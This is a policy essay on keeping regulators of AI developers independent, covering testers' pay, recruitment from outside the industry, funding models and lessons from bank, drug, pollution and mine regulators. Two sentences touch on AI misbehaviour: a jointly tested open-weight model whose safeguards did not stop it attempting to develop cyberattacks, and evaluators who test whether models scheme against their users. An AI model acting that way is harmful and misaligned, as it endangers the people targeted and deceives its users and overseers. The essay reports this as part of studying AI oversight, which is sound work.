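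The centre's budget is a tighter limit. IFP estimates that a technical employee on a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. The centre's regular $10 million would pay for 28 such people and leave almost nothing for computing. If overheads rose in proportion, the same money would pay for only 13 people on salaries of $400,000. IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million.

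The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive" and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. The ceilings are an obstacle, but the expense is more a matter of choice, since 200 people paid $400,000 each would cost about $143 million a year by IFP's ratio, less than the budget of one NIST laboratory.

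An agency that trains outsiders may be able to pay them less at first, but within a few years it will need good pay as much as an agency that hires from developers. A scientist at a national laboratory or an inspector at another agency already works for government pay, and no developer is offering her $390,000. After three years of testing frontier models, however, she will be one of the few people who know how to do it, and developers may well make that offer. Hoping for it could draw her towards the industry, as it seems to have drawn Australian nursing-home inspectors.

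Several American proposals instead borrow people from industry. Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme, lets company employees take leave, work full time for the government and keep their deferred pay. By June 2026 it had hired about 200 technologists for more than 20 agencies, Kupor says, and the first had arrived directly from a partner company. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* suggests a reserve of technical staff who would serve without interrupting their private careers. These ideas make sense for repairing a government computer system or responding to a cyberattack, but they would be a bad way to staff an enforcement team, because the official would have colleagues at the company, money still due from it and a job to go back to.

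### Other professions

The alternatives to former developer staff differ in what they know and in whom they know.

| Recruits | What they would bring | Whom they may already know |
|---|---|---|
| Academics in AI | How models work, though seldom the newest ones from the inside | Former students and co-authors at developers |
| National-laboratory scientists | Biological, chemical and nuclear hazards; careful measurement | Developers' staff, through joint computing projects |
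| Security and intelligence staff | Hacking, secrecy and how attackers behave | Developers, as suppliers to their agencies |
| Inspectors from aviation, nuclear or medicines regulation | Gathering evidence and confronting a company | Hardly anyone at a developer |
| Lawyers | Building a case that survives in court | Law firms that defend developers |
| Auditors | Checking a company's records against its claims | Accounting firms that work for developers |

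Someone from outside the industry can still belong to the social world around it. Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, told an audience that he had no technical training. He joined the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, on loan from his university, on the same day as Christiano. But he had been on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when it created Open Philanthropy, the AI safety field's main funder, and he knew a good number of people there.

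Government scientists and intelligence officers also have links to the AI industry. The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk. An intelligence officer who moves to the regulator might worry more about her old agency losing a tool it relies on than about upsetting a friend.

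Inspectors from other industries have the fewest ties to AI companies, but they also know the least about AI models. How much that matters depends on the task. In the example of the missing safety test, an auditor could have found the gap by comparing the list of required tests with the company's records, and a lawyer could have drafted the formal notice. The regulator needed an AI specialist only to judge whether another test already covered the same hazard. Under laws like California's, much of enforcement consists of checking whether a company followed its published plans.

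Even testing a model for dangerous abilities draws partly on knowledge from outside the AI industry. IFP expects the centre to develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear hazards with agencies that already have the expertise. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists biological security experts, software engineers and measurement scientists among the staff, alongside AI researchers. It also shows that the centre accepts only American citizens and that none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, which leaves little room to try any recruitment policy at present.

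### Training outsiders

Older regulators have often trained their own experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission teaches inspectors at its own centre in Tennessee, which has simulated control rooms. Federal bank regulators put recruits through several years of training before commissioning them as examiners, and since 1989 Congress has let these agencies set pay outside the ordinary federal scale.

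The results are hard to separate from everything else these agencies did. Higher pay and a long apprenticeship did not stop bank regulators from siding with the banks before the financial crisis. Shared training seems to have worked better for the Forest Service, though the agency also moved its rangers often. SEC accountants became less lenient towards their old firms over time, which fits the idea that an agency can gradually give people a new identity. But trainees will pick up whatever attitude to enforcement their teachers have.

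Recruits are harder to train in AI because the subject changes so quickly. An inspector's knowledge of a nuclear plant stays useful for decades, but a recruit who spent two years learning to test AI models would finish with knowledge of outdated ones. Studying the most recent American models closely also requires the developer's help.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a way to avoid this. NDTV notes that the American centre has published assessments of Chinese ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July 2026 the centre and the British institute together tested another, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Khanna writes that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind the American frontier. A biologist or an aviation inspector could therefore learn to test a nearly current model without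 asking an American company for access or meeting anyone who works there.

Trained staff also need a reason to stay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* proposes a dedicated AI career track for the US military, with its own training and special pay, so that specialists don't have to give up promotion. A civilian version would give testers a senior post to aim for inside government, but its jobs would have to be more secure than recent federal ones. In February 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to Lawfare. Reich said the following month that, as far as he knew, the cuts had not reached the institute. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, so cuts like this would fall first on the outsiders an agency had just begun to train.

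### Do outsiders stay outsiders?

A recruit with no friends at a developer may make some after she is hired. The American centre works mostly in person, has an office in downtown San Francisco and serves as the industry's main point of contact in government. An inspector who moved there from another city would have to make new friends, and many of the people she met would work in AI. The experiments by Waytz and colleagues suggest that her contacts at the companies would have only a small effect on her decisions if they never became more than acquaintances. If they became close friends, hiring her from outside would have given the agency a few years of independence, much as rotation does.

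Outsiders may also be easier to impress. Kwak feared that bank regulators were easily impressed when famous economists endorsed models the regulators could not follow. Someone who has worked at an AI developer has seen its staff cut corners and make mistakes, and can probably tell when a confident engineer is guessing.

The most serious weakness is that an outsider may have to ask the company what her findings mean. The example of ten findings can show the effect, again with invented numbers. Suppose an outsider has no reluctance and the usual effort of 2, but the company's engineers persuade her that each finding is 3 points less serious than it is. She opens a case when

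severity − 3 > 2,

so she opens only the five findings above 5, the same ones as the inspector with a friend at the company. If her inexperience raises her effort to 4, she opens just three. A colleague who knew the technology could help her a great deal. If that colleague's advice cut the company's influence on her judgement from 3 points to 1 and her effort from 4 to 3, she would open six cases. The colleague will probably have worked for a developer, but it need not be the one under inspection.

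## Does it matter who pays the regulator?

If a regulator's funding depends on a developer's goodwill, everyone who works for the regulator has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, including outsiders who have never met anyone there. When one inspector has a friend at the company, the agency can give her cases to a colleague. Reassigning cases doesn't help when the problem is funding, because the same money pays every colleague's salary.

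In the invented example of ten findings, an inspector with no friends at the company opened the eight with severity above 2. Suppose the company could take its fees to another regulator, and worry about losing them raises the threshold by 2 for everyone in the office. She now opens only the six findings above 4, as would any stranger who replaced her. An inspector whose friendship had already raised the threshold by 3 would open only the three above 7.

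The worry can also lead managers to mistake friendliness for good work. A manager whose budget depends on a company will tend to value staff who get along with that company, and may see an inspector who annoys it as a problem.

### Who can withhold the money, and when

| Model | Example | Who can withhold the money | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The British and American AI testing bodies | Ministers and legislators | At each budget |
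| Compulsory levy | New York's new AI office | Legislators; a company only by leaving the market | When the law changes |
| Fee per application | American drug reviews | A company, by not applying; legislators, by letting the fee law lapse | At each application or renewal of the law |
| Fees, with a choice of regulator | American banks | A company, by switching regulator | Almost any time |
| Company chooses and pays its examiner | Pollution audits in Gujarat, India | The company | At each new contract |
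| Philanthropy | Some independent evaluators of AI | The donor | At each new grant |

How much of a regulator's budget a company supplies matters less than whether the company can stop paying. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. A plant's owner can lobby Congress, which decides how much the agency may spend, but it can't take its fees to another regulator after a harsh inspection report.

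### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this subject took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports, but plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 for an audit, and some auditors probably never took the measurements.

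Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system at about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant got.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning.
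- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often by a small margin. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit when 59 percent did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The reforms cut the rate of false passes by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms.

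About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of that gap. Capping extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers think those readings were genuine.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour only where a severe penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was under one and a half times the limit.

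The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the reforms were introduced together. Drawing auditors at random also broke up any friendships between auditors and plant managers. There are two hints that money mattered. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonuses began. And the old three-year limit, a form of rotation, had not prevented false readings while the plants were choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they checked.

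### Banks that could change regulators

American banks can choose their regulator by choosing between a national and a state charter. A nationally chartered bank answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, while a state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The Comptroller's office gets almost all its income from fees on the banks it supervises, and most state departments also charge fees, so an agency that loses a large bank loses income.

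*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) compares the ratings of banks that switched charters with those of banks that did not. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs immediate attention). Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter and about half of those that switched got a better rating.

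Banks that switch regulators may get better ratings for innocent reasons. Regulators are supposed to accept only sound banks, and a bank may move to the agency whose judgement suits its business. To account for this, Rezende used the regulators' fee schedules, which depend on a bank's size and have odd jumps that change over time. These schedules gave some banks a reason to switch that was unrelated to their soundness. Switching still raised a bank's chance of a good rating to almost 100 percent. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched were also more likely to fail, which suggests that the new regulator had rated them generously.

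Competition between regulators may also have benefits. Rosen, in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found that some banks improved their performance by switching regulators when they changed strategy, and that others escaped examiners who wanted to do as little work as possible. A bank may therefore switch to leave a lazy regulator as well as a strict one.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks, is the best-known case of a regulator that depended on its banks for funding. The mortgage lender Countrywide planned to give up its national charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to OTS, which some considered more tolerant, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS*. The savings bank Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget, or at least $30 million a year. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles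 Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* reports that OTS recorded over 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008 but began no formal enforcement proceedings.

Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* describes how the bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), treated banks as "constituents". One OTS official called it unsafe to lend without asking about a borrower's income or assets, and the regional official in charge of the bank's examiners dismissed him as a "lone ranger". When federal regulators drafted tighter guidance on risky mortgages, OTS argued against it using Washington Mutual's data on how much business the bank would lose.

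The former head of OTS told senators that a run by depositors sank WaMu and that regulators were not to blame, according to the Los Angeles Times article *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. A run explains why the bank closed that week, but not why OTS spent five years recording problems without forcing the bank to fix them.

Fees are not the whole explanation, though, because the relationship between two agencies also protected the bank. The FDIC insured the bank's deposits and charged nothing for supervision, yet it took no enforcement action of its own. A senior FDIC official told investigators that doing so would have been seen as an "act of war" that damaged relations with other regulators.

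A lack of funding can also make an agency more lenient, even when no company threatens its income. State bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones partly because they lacked money and staff, and Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in the states with the most lenient examiners.

In 2010 Congress abolished OTS and made it harder for banks to switch regulators.

### Fees for reviewing drugs

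Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. These fees now cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. Critics argue that an agency that depends on companies' money will come to see them as customers. Defenders reply that reviews often took more than two years before the fees, which paid for more reviewers and got useful drugs to patients much sooner.

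The FDA's arrangement is safer than the one at OTS. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States can't go to another regulator. It pays the application fee, more than $4 million for a new drug with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Companies also pay yearly fees on approved drugs, but one more approval brings in no extra money because the FDA adjusts its rates to raise a fixed total.

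The industry exerts its influence when the law comes up for renewal, every five years. Beforehand, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will pay for and how fast reviewers must work. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would have to cut many reviewers, so both sides want a deal. Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If it is right, the harm came from rushing to meet deadlines the industry had helped set, and had little to do with friendship with a particular company.

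### Independence from politicians

Ending a regulator's reliance on company money usually gives politicians more power over it. Congress tried to avoid both problems when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that Kwak's visitors were setting up in 2010. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, so it doesn't need a yearly vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

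This funding arrangement meant that outsiders could not easily cut off the bureau's money, but it gave the bureau less protection than its designers had hoped. A 2020 Supreme Court ruling let presidents dismiss the bureau's director at will, so a president could appoint a replacement who would refuse the money. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who was also President Trump's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next instalment, and ordered staff to stop most of their work. That July, Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half.

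The American AI testing centre, CAISI, has much weaker protection. Reich said that Congress had never authorised or funded its predecessor, which ran on "couch change" left over in the Commerce Department's budget.

In about April 2026, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters, which cited The Information: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior staff the administration planned to move in October would report to them. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which is a reasonable concern if the centre's tests are meant to inform quick decisions about releases.

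The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described the centre's informal reporting line to the White House. In the article, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, warned that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for executive discretion and secrecy. President Trump had also asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how the government would monitor it.

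No evidence has emerged that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders could hardly tell, because the centre has stopped publishing. Political control would not always help the companies either, since the government made Anthropic withdraw two models. The more likely effect is that examiners learn which companies are in favour. A legal duty to publish test results within a fixed time would help, because outsiders would notice missing reports.

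### How AI testers get their money

Taxes also fund the British institute, which receives about $80 million a year, compared with CAISI's $10 million. Developers can't cut the institute's budget, but ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain could. The European AI Office draws on the EU budget.

OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money. Reich says developers might want this because outside tests let a company say that it isn't the only judge of its own models, and may help it defend itself if a model later causes a disaster. He worried that people would treat the institute's narrow tests as proof that a model was safe. Developers may be less keen to fund an agency that can also fine them.

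New York's office, inside the state's financial regulator, will charge fees to the large developers that the state's law covers. These fees are a levy, because a developer can't move to a rival office and would find it costly to leave the state. The weakness is that few companies will pay them. If five developers split equally the $84 million a year that IFP thinks a fully equipped federal centre needs, each would supply a fifth of the budget, more than Washington Mutual gave OTS. No developer could withhold its share alone, but together they could lobby the legislature to cut the total. New York could limit this risk by fixing the total several years ahead and dividing it by a formula, such as each company's revenue, so that officials don't have to bargain over the fees.

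Independent evaluators mostly depend on donors, developers or both. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their users, started out with philanthropic grants and has since taken on commercial work. OpenAI has said that it offers to pay its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

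Such a promise helps, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to please the developer that awards it. Refusing payment doesn't solve the problem either, because developers also control access. The Associated Press notes that they can limit what evaluators see and can do without their evaluations. For an organisation that exists to test frontier models, losing access could be as bad as losing its income.

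A version of the Gujarat scheme would address both problems. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the evaluator and require the developer to give it access. A second team would rerun a fifth of the tests without warning, which costs less for software than for smokestack emissions. Evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Finding an independent second team would be harder, because its members may well be friends with the first team. Gujarat had engineering colleges with no stake in the audits.

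In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-led body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that nearly all American brokerage firms must join. Its members fund it through fees, and it can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises it. Because membership is compulsory, a firm can't escape a harsh ruling by leaving, as a bank could leave its regulator. A similar body for AI could also pay higher salaries than government can, which would ease the shortage of testers.

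But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them matter much to its budget. An AI body might have five members, and its staff and directors would probably come from a small group who already know one another. Much would depend on who oversaw the body, as the SEC oversees FINRA. An overseer with $10 million a year would struggle to overrule a body that knew far more and could hire away the overseer's staff.

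### Salaries and grants from outside

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets universities and non-profits lend staff to federal agencies. Stanford lent Reich to the US AI Safety Institute, and he says one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything". He finds the law rather strange.

A similar staff loan caused a political row. In 2021 Jason Matheny, a White House adviser, used the Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from a technology policy centre that Matheny had founded at Georgetown University. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost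 all of the centre's funding. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which later supported the chip restrictions.

Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that such staff might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The evidence of improper influence is weak. Taxpayers ultimately paid Buchanan's salary, Anthropic's letter supporting the restrictions came only in 2025, and donors often fund people who already agree with them. Reich's case is a clearer example of outside money, because Stanford paid the cost, but a university has much less at stake in a model's test results than a developer does.

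Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit personally, but if the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well. The transfer also did not change personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company himself in 2025. He had disclosed the marriage publicly.

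A grantee may go easy on a company because its donor knows people there, even if the donor never asks it to. Taking money from several unconnected donors would help, since no single donor could then close the organisation by withdrawing. That is difficult in a field with one dominant funder. By one account, METR avoided the foundation's money to limit conflicts of interest and so took a large share of what other donors had to give, which left smaller groups more dependent on the foundation.

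## Can enforcement stay firm while the relationships remain?

Inspectors may like the people they inspect even when their agency has secure funding. Rotation, recusal and outside recruitment are meant to keep officials away from their friends, but the agency loses some knowledge with each. Some scholars would rather keep the relationships, because inspectors who know a company well find out more and get more problems fixed. An agency that keeps them then needs to prevent one official's reluctance from blocking a case.

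### What a regulator gains from closeness

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers both a good and a bad example of closeness to industry. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes how, since 1975, the FAA has promised not to punish airlines and their staff for safety problems they report, except in cases such as crimes. By one estimate, these reporting programmes have produced about 900,000 reports, which the agency previously had no way to collect. Fatal accidents on commercial airlines have fallen dramatically since the 1960s, although Reiss accepts that many other things changed too.

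Enforcement failed at Southwest Airlines. In 2007, many of its planes were found to be violating a mandatory safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. According to Reiss, an FAA inspector had apparently raised the problem as early as 2003, but the agency did nothing because its principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's senior managers. FAA staff also warned Southwest about upcoming inspections.

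The FAA was lenient in both cases, but under the reporting programmes it made a public promise of leniency that many airlines could use (73 signed up between 1990 and 2009), whereas it did Southwest a private favour.

Inspectors who are friendly with company staff also learn more from them. Ayres and Braithwaite report in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that safety directors at coal mines and nursing directors at care homes would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. Inspectors who behaved like police got few such tips. An inspector can therefore use a good relationship with one person in a company to build a case against another.

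The best figures come from banking. The Comptroller's office supervised national banks from more than 60 field offices and sometimes merged a small one into a larger neighbour. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela compared banks that lost their nearby office with similar banks in the same area. Relative to those banks, the affected banks' ratio of core capital to assets fell 3.7 percent and their dividends rose 10 percent, according to the researchers' summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017). More of the affected banks failed two to three years later.

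In *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage use office closures by all three federal bank regulators between 2002 and 2013 to test whether closeness mainly produces capture or better monitoring. Banks whose supervisors moved away increased their lending by 6 to 10 percent and took more risk, and those that lost an office before the 2008 crisis were more likely to fail during it. The effect was larger where the new office was further away. If nearby supervisors had mostly been soft, these banks should have become safer.

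These studies measure distance rather than friendship, and they show only the net effect of distance. A nearby supervisor could be softer on people she knows and still do more good than a distant one, because she notices more. Lim and colleagues studied small local banks with visiting examiners, so their result may not hold for a giant bank with examiners working inside it.

In *Why regulators need to get back on the beat* (2023), an interview for ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, John Braithwaite and the social scientist Valerie Braithwaite urged regulators to return to the field after the pandemic had pushed more of their work onto screens. Valerie Braithwaite warned that regulators who rely on data miss whatever the data leaves out. John Braithwaite pointed to inspectors stationed in dangerous American coal mines in the 1970s and in Korean banks after the 1998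 crisis. He thought the results were good and the risk of capture manageable, though the interview gives no figures for either case.

### Why cooperation and capture grow together

Ayres and Braithwaite build on Scholz's enforcement game. His figures are easier to compare if 25 tons of pollution and $1 million each count as one point. Each cell gives the company's points and then the agency's, and both sides want more points.

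| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies in good faith** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company evades** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the agency is flexible until the company cheats and strict from then on. Cheating gains the company one point now and costs it one point in every later round. Let *δ* be the value the company puts on the next round compared with this one, which depends on its patience and on the chance that there will be a next round. Cheating doesn't pay if

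*δ* / (1 − *δ*) > 1, which means *δ* > 0.5.

A patient company that is sure of meeting the same inspector might value the next round at 0.9 of the current one. If rotation cuts the chance of meeting her again to one half, and her successor ignores her agreements, *δ* falls to 0.45 and the company does better by cheating. A successor who reads the file and honours the agreements would prevent this.

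Inspectors and companies are more likely to meet again when an agency oversees few companies, covers a single industry, or keeps the same inspectors year after year. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore think the low prosecution rates of Australian agencies with these features are as consistent with successful cooperation as with capture.

They mainly argue that the same conditions favour both cooperation and capture. Repeated meetings can help a regulator and a firm build trust, but can also let them test each other's willingness to exchange bribes and continue the exchange. Rotating staff, limiting their discretion and having agencies cover many industries make both capture and cooperation harder.

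To add sympathy for the company to the game, suppose an official gives weight *a* to the company's points and 1 − *a* to the agency's. If the company complies, flexibility is worth 3 to her and strictness is worth 4 − 3*a*. If it cheats, flexibility is worth 1 + 3*a* and strictness is worth 2. Once *a* passes one third, she prefers to be flexible whatever the company does.

When social ties weaken an inspector's enforcement, one benefit is that she no longer hounds a company that is behaving well, which Ayres and Braithwaite call efficient capture. But she has also stopped punishing cheats, and a company that knows this will cheat.

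The two effects need not start at the same value of *a*. If cheating did more harm, so that the agency scored 0 instead of 1 when a company fooled it, she would keep punishing cheats until *a* reached one half. Between one third and one half, her sympathy would do only good. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that agencies can train staff to disapprove both of bullying an honest company and of letting a dishonest one off. Having a friend at a company makes that harder, because it raises *a* only for that company.

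### The mines of New South Wales

*Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) describes how the mines inspectorate in New South Wales, Australia, went from extreme leniency to frequent prosecution. For decades it relied on advice and persuasion. At the Baryulgil asbestos mine, inspectors routinely gave managers warning of a visit, so managers had time to clean up. In one seven-year period, 33 people died in the state's coal mines and the inspectorate prosecuted nobody.

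In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke into old, flooded workings and drowned. Under pressure from the mining union, the government set up a separate investigations unit, staffed mainly by former police officers, and told inspectors to get tough. By August 2008 the department had won 33 prosecutions under a policy it adopted in 1999.

Gunningham and Sinclair interviewed people at 13 mines, as well as company executives, inspectors and union officials. Most inspectors and managers agreed that people had largely stopped sharing information. One inspector said managers refused to talk without a lawyer 10 to 20 percent of the time. A mining company complained that lessons from a death took more than two years to reach other mines, because nobody would speak during the litigation. Inspectors stopped giving advice in case a company later used it as a defence.

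Managers who feared prosecution had reason to exaggerate the damage, but inspectors reported it too. Whether the mines became safer is unknown, because there were too few deaths to compare from year to year and older injury records were poor.

The companies' anger may also have been more about whom the department prosecuted than how often. At Gretley, the managers had relied on inaccurate plans of the old workings supplied by a government agency, and the court held that they should have checked the plans. Gunningham and Sinclair propose that regulators decide whether to prosecute based on the danger, the company's record and the degree of blame, whether or not anyone has died. A minority of inspectors already tried persuasion first and punished only companies that refused to change, and mines that dealt with these inspectors reported high trust.

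### Giving somebody else the right to act

Ayres and Braithwaite's own solution is tripartism, which gives a role in enforcement to a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group. The third party has the right to see all the information the regulator sees, to have a seat when the regulator and the company negotiate, and to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

The last step of the betrayal argument fails under tripartism, because someone else can open the case that an official won't open against her friend. Tripartism also makes her decision easier, because she can truthfully tell him that the union has the same file and would act if she didn't.

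In the model, a company that wants to cheat safely must win over the agency and every group with the right to sue. If winning over each one costs *L*, *N* groups raise the total from *L* to (*N* + 1)*L*, while the gain from cheating stays the same. Adding groups works against lobbying and bribes, but less well against friendship, which may cost the company nothing. The groups' leaders therefore need to come from outside the social circle of the regulator and the company.

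Third parties can also be too aggressive. Ayres and Braithwaite think exclusion is often the cause, since a group that can't see the evidence or influence the outcome has most to gain from a public fight. They called their case for tripartism purely theoretical. Scholz compared 34 American states and found that workplace safety enforcement prevented fewer injuries where labour was more involved. But involvement meant filing complaints, which poor enforcement may have provoked. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that most workers' safety representatives in Australia, where several states gave them strong rights, would probably not start a case against their own employer.

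People use a right to sue when the law rewards them for suing. The article *Tripartism* (1991) notes that after Congress revived the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf, many cases followed, mostly against defence contractors.

The effort needed to act matters as much as the right to act. In the example of ten findings, the inspector with a friend at the company dropped those with severity 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a lawsuit takes so much effort that a union sues only over findings with severity above 6. The inspector would have opened all of those anyway, so the union recovers none of the dropped cases. If a simple complaint procedure lowers the threshold to 3, the union acts on two of the three dropped cases, those with severity 4 and 5.

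### Taking the choice away from the friend

A penalty fixed in advance removes the official's discretion to let a case go. Her friends in industry also have less reason to feel betrayed, since she had no choice. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to an army that burns the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows the army can't retreat.

But fixed penalties may only move discretion to an earlier stage. Ayres and Braithwaite note that juries who think death is too harsh for rape will not convict, and that many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers who face mandatory prison. An inspector who knows that recording a missing safety test will cost her friend's company $1 million has more reason not to record it. Fixed penalties therefore work best when they are modest, or when someone other than the inspector creates the record that triggers them.

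Obliging officials can also get around a fixed rule by tampering with the figures that trigger it. American regulators must restrict banks whose capital falls below set levels. Kwak describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac backdate an injection of capital, which allowed the bank to avoid extra restrictions from the FDIC.

Separating inspection from sanctions means that another team decides on the penalty. The inspector doesn't have to put her friend's name on a formal notice, so the sanction feels less like her own act of disloyalty. But she still decides what to write down and what to pass on.

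The investigations unit in New South Wales worked roughly this way. Some inspectors complained that it blamed individuals too readily and that they had to repair the relationship with the company afterwards. But one inspector, who had lost patience with a company after a series of similar incidents, called in the unit and let it do the whole investigation. A rule that sends every finding above a certain severity to a separate team would help inspectors who are reluctant to refer a company, because choosing to refer it is itself a betrayal of the relationship.

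A second review can catch cases that were never opened, but only if reviewers see more than the proposed sanctions. They also need a random sample of closed cases and some repeat inspections, like those the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Reviewers should come from a different social network than the inspector, because colleagues who share an office are a weaker check. Kwak suggests the White House office that reviews regulations, whose staff are generalists, or panels of outside academics.

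### Disagreement, publication and tip-offs

If officials sincerely share an industry's view rather than protecting friends in it, removing their discretion or adding reviewers with the same view may not help. For that problem, Kwak proposes a devil's advocate inside the agency to argue against the prevailing opinion, and a public advocate to represent consumers in its proceedings. The public advocate's professional duty to consumers can also compete with loyalty to a friend at the company.

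The experimental evidence is indirect. Kwak cites a study in which people playing opposing sides in a lawsuit had to list the weaknesses of their own case. The exercise removed their bias towards their own side and made it easier to settle. An agency could copy it without appointing anyone new, by requiring inspectors to write down the best argument for a sanction before they close a case.

An appointed critic can also be ignored. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Fed didn't change its policy. A critic needs some power, such as the right to open a case or to receive a published reply. The job may also need a fixed term, because socialising with colleagues could make a critic less willing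 to contradict them.

Published findings and contact logs let outsiders look for cases the regulator did not pursue. Gary Gensler could say how much of his agency's time went to large institutions because somebody had counted the meetings. Logs miss friendships, however, and too much recording can stop people talking. In New South Wales, the engineering inspectors kept the trust of mine engineers partly through quarterly meetings where nobody took minutes. A log of who met whom, and when, would probably not have harmed those meetings, but a transcript might have ended them.

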